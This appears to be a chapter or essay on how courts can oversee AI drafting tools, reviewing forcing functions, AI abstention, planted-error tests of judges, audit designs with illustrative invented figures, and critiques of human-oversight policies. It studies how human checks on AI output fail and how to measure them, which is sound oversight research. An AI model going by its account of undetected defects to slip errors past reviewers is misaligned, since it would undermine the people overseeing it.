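Medicine and aviation use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to make people think before they act. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such functions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the advice straight away, with an explanation. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for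 it.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice straight away followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those with a forcing step. The first group found the right ingredient in 8 percent of these cases, the second in 27 percent, and people with no AI in 49 percent. Forcing steps therefore restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. They didn't improve overall accuracy, and none was significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best.

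By the strictest measure, which required participants to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. The more participants liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A court that lets its judges choose the design they find most pleasant may therefore end up with one of the less effective ones.

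Advice can still sway people who decide before seeing it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates before they saw the AI's, yet on average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether it was better or worse than their own. The effect seemed stronger under time pressure. A judge who has settled on $5,000 in attorney fees and then opens a draft awarding $9,000 might well end up near $7,000. She would at least have a record of the $5,000, so she or an auditor could see how far the draft had moved her.

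Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a version that is closer to drafting. They had 214 people use AI for writing tasks, and the AI produced both a plan of its steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't make the task feel more demanding. Combining the two seemed to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose safeguards by popularity.

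For the motion about the builder's emails, a judge might have to write down what the draft assumes before opening it. She could write that the homeowner doesn't already have the emails, which would give her a reason to look for page forty.

That exercise takes a few minutes, but deciding the whole motion first means reading the file, so the software saves the judge little work beyond the writing. A busy judge will be tempted to skim the file, type "grant" and open the draft. Because she entered a decision before seeing the draft, nobody could tell from the record that the safeguard had failed.

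### Information without a recommendation

A court can also buy software that finds and organises material but never proposes an outcome, so the judge has no recommendation to adopt. The best evidence for this approach comes from Kentucky, where Albright found that adding a recommendation changed bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. For text, the nearest evidence is an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which highlighting saved law students time without lowering the quality of their work.

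The court gives up the time a finished draft would save, and it may also give up good advice. Kentucky's legislature wanted more people released without money bail, and the predictions alone hadn't achieved that.

This safeguard is likely to fail because the software still selects the material. If it highlights twelve passages that favour the homeowner and two that favour the builder, it has come close to recommending a ruling. A risk score on its own can also pull people's estimates towards it. A judge can still paste the highlighted passages into a chatbot and ask who should win.

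### Drafting both outcomes

At little extra cost, a language model can write two orders, one granting the motion and one denying it. The judge then has to choose between them, and she can see from their differences what the choice depends on. For the builder's emails, the choice depended on what the supplier had already handed over.

Nobody appears to have tested this with judges. Doctors do something similar when they name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. But when Bansal and colleagues showed people the argument for an AI's second choice, people agreed with the AI less often and their accuracy did not improve significantly. The weaker results for the "what if" questions in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment are also a little discouraging, since those questions too asked people to imagine a different course.

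Reading a second draft might take the judge fifteen minutes, far less than reading the file, but she may read both drafts instead of the file. If the software's search step missed page forty, both drafts will omit it, and the one that denies the motion will rely on a weaker argument, such as the cost of the search. The judge would then reject that argument and feel that she had considered both sides. The right answer may also be in neither draft, as with the order covering only the January and February emails. A judge who favours one side from the start would also have a polished order for that side, and wouldn't have to find out whether she could write one herself.

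### Letting the system abstain

A system that can identify when its advice is likely to be wrong or useless could withhold it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the user's decision. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this selective advice than with advice on every case.

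Abstention also changes how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised some of them every time and abstained in randomly chosen cases for the rest, although the researchers told this second group that it advised selectively. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views, while other people tended to accept less.

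Judges presumably belong to the first group, so a tool that abstains would make them more receptive to its advice. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so greater acceptance was good. But in court, a judge might reasonably infer that any draft the tool does produce is safe.

That inference could cancel out the benefit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts would be wrong. The system withholds the 100 it rates least likely to be correct, including 30 of the wrong ones. The judge gets the other 900, of which 20, or 2.2 percent, are wrong. In the earlier example, a 6-minute check was worth a judge's time only if more than 3 percent of drafts were wrong. She would therefore have checked every draft at the original 5 percent error rate and caught all 50 mistakes, but at 2.2 percent she stops checking and signs 20 wrong orders.

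A court could avoid this by requiring the check regardless of the error rate. Abstention would then save no checking time on the 900 drafts, and the court would have to write 100 orders unaided. Abstention would also not catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. For example, if the software fails to detect a missing page, its confidence score for the draft may not fall.

### Planting known errors

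A court could plant errors in some drafts to see whether the judge notices, just as airport scanners sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a picture of a harmless bag to test the operator. Judges can't easily learn by introspection whether they would catch such errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Many missed the defects but were highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier study with 12 people, participants realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible work without properly evaluating it.

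The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. An invented case tests whether the judge looks up citations, whereas deleting the builder's best argument from the draft tests whether she reads his opposition. The court also has to count false alarms, because a judge who rejects every draft will catch every planted error without being any better at telling good drafts from bad ones than a judge who signs everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real problems from harmless variation.

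Planting errors can also make checking worthwhile again. If the tool is wrong in 2 percent of drafts and the court plants errors in another 2 percent, then 4 percent of the drafts the judge sees are wrong. That is above the 3 percent at which a 6-minute check becomes worth her time, provided that missing a planted error is about as bad for her as missing a real one.

A planted error in a live case could end up in a signed order unless someone intercepted it, and the judge's time on it would be wasted. Motions that judges have already decided are safer to use, but a judge who knows she is being tested will be more careful than usual. If she catches eight of ten planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent, which is too wide for judging an individual. Results pooled across a court could still show which kinds of error judges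 tend to miss.

### An audit of 1,000 motions

A court that wants to measure how much its software influences rulings has to keep the original proposals, since none of these safeguards measures that influence. In an audit of 1,000 motions to compel, for example, the court would save each draft before the judge could edit it, along with the model version and instructions used. It would also log when she opened the draft and each filing, keep the signed order, note whether each side had a lawyer, and later add any appeal or correction.

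The court should keep everything the judge could see, as Imai and colleagues were able to do in Utah, because an override may rest on a fact that the tool lacked. It should also record the terms of each order, not just "grant" or "deny", because an AI draft might widen an order from two months of emails to six without changing whether the judge grants the motion. Judges in Dane County could order drug testing or tell a defendant to stay away from someone, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* left those conditions out for simplicity.

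The software writes a draft for every motion, but a random half of the drafts stay hidden until the judge has ruled. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe a tool in this position as "silently deployed". Afterwards, experienced lawyers who don't know what the draft proposed, or whether the judge saw it, read the full file and decide which result was right. The audit might produce these invented figures, which for simplicity allow only two outcomes per motion:

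| | Draft shown (500 motions) | Draft hidden (500 motions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling matched the draft | 425 | 375 |
| Ruling matched a wrong draft (50 in each group) | 30 | 10 |
| Ruling departed from a correct draft (450 in each group) | 55 | 85 |
| Wrong rulings in total | 85 | 95 |

Judges agreed with 85 percent of the drafts they saw, but they would have agreed with 75 percent without seeing them. The drafts therefore changed about 10 percent of rulings (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 15). Judges over-relied on wrong drafts, reaching the wrong result in 30 of 50 cases when they saw the draft and in 10 of 50 when it was hidden (second row of the table). Overall, seeing the drafts caused about 20 mistakes and prevented about 30.

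That is a net improvement of 10 rulings in 500, or 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The court would need about 11,600 motions to have an 80 percent probability of detecting a difference that small. An audit of 1,000 motions could show that drafts influence judges, and that judges follow bad drafts, without showing whether the court is better off with the software.

The logging takes little effort, but reading 1,000 files at two hours each would take a lawyer about a year. The court also loses the time that the hidden drafts would have saved.

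After seeing hundreds of drafts, a judge may rule differently even when the draft is hidden, because she has learned what the tool tends to propose or lost some of her own habits. Raji and Liu discuss such distortions in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), using data from the Dane County trial. A test for spillover between cases in that trial found none, but it may have been too weak to detect any. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

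Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning each judge a schedule of access to AI drafts for the whole experiment, instead of assigning access case by case. Some judges would always see drafts, some never would, and others would start or stop at staggered dates. The court could then separate the effect of seeing a draft for the first time from the effect of growing used to drafts. If drafts improve accuracy by 4 percentage points at first but growing used to them later lowers it by 6, the overall effect is a loss of 2 points, though a short experiment would have shown a gain. The court could also compare judges who lose access partway through with those who never had it, to see whether they decide equally well. The estimates would be less precise than in an experiment that assigns cases, because a court has far fewer judges than motions and judges differ a great deal.

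A court's audit might require judges to explain their overrides, since Angelova and colleagues found that the best judges made better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. But if judges have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the algorithm becomes the easier choice. The court should also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

### When oversight protects the system

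Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the more basic objection that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the protection oversight rules promise against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green argues that the rules also do harm, because they create a false sense of security about adopting flawed systems and let vendors and policymakers escape responsibility for the results.

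In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores from a secret formula, partly because it expected them to exercise discretion over the scores. It required warnings to accompany the scores but gave no sign that anyone had tested whether these would help judges exercise that discretion. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings, bail decisions stayed the same.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

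The idea fits a judge imperfectly. She has more power than a machine operator because she can refuse to use the draft, and a recommendation may let her share the blame for an unpopular release. The idea applies better to the people who work for her. Two federal judges who withdrew faulty orders wrote letters attributing the errors to an intern and a law clerk. The idea would also apply to a judge whose court bought a drafting tool, tripled her caseload and reminded her that she was personally responsible for every line.

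One reply to Green is that imperfect human oversight still has some use. Forcing steps reduced how often people followed wrong advice, and the lung pathologists in the 2026 trial were misled by only about a tenth of their system's errors. Another reply is that judges using AI should be compared with judges working alone, who also make mistakes. In the invented audit, judges followed most of the wrong drafts they saw but still made slightly fewer mistakes overall than judges working alone. Neither reply helps a court that doesn't know how well its own judges catch errors, and this is Green's strongest point.

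Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a public body should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the body could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This goes well beyond the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to have competence, training and support but doesn't require evidence that they catch mistakes.

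Courts never demanded such proof for law clerks, but a clerk's mistakes don't spread across a whole court as a shared tool's can. A more serious objection is that suppliers replace their models every few months, so a trial of 11,600 motions would be out of date before it finished.

A court could instead run a smaller test of the judges' oversight. It might take 200 motions that judges have already decided, plant a serious omission in the drafts for half of them, and randomly assign each file to a judge with the draft or a judge without it. The court would publish the pass mark in advance, for instance that judges with drafts must miss no more of the omitted arguments than judges without them. It could repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The Los Angeles court already has the material, since it says it is testing its tool on decided motions.
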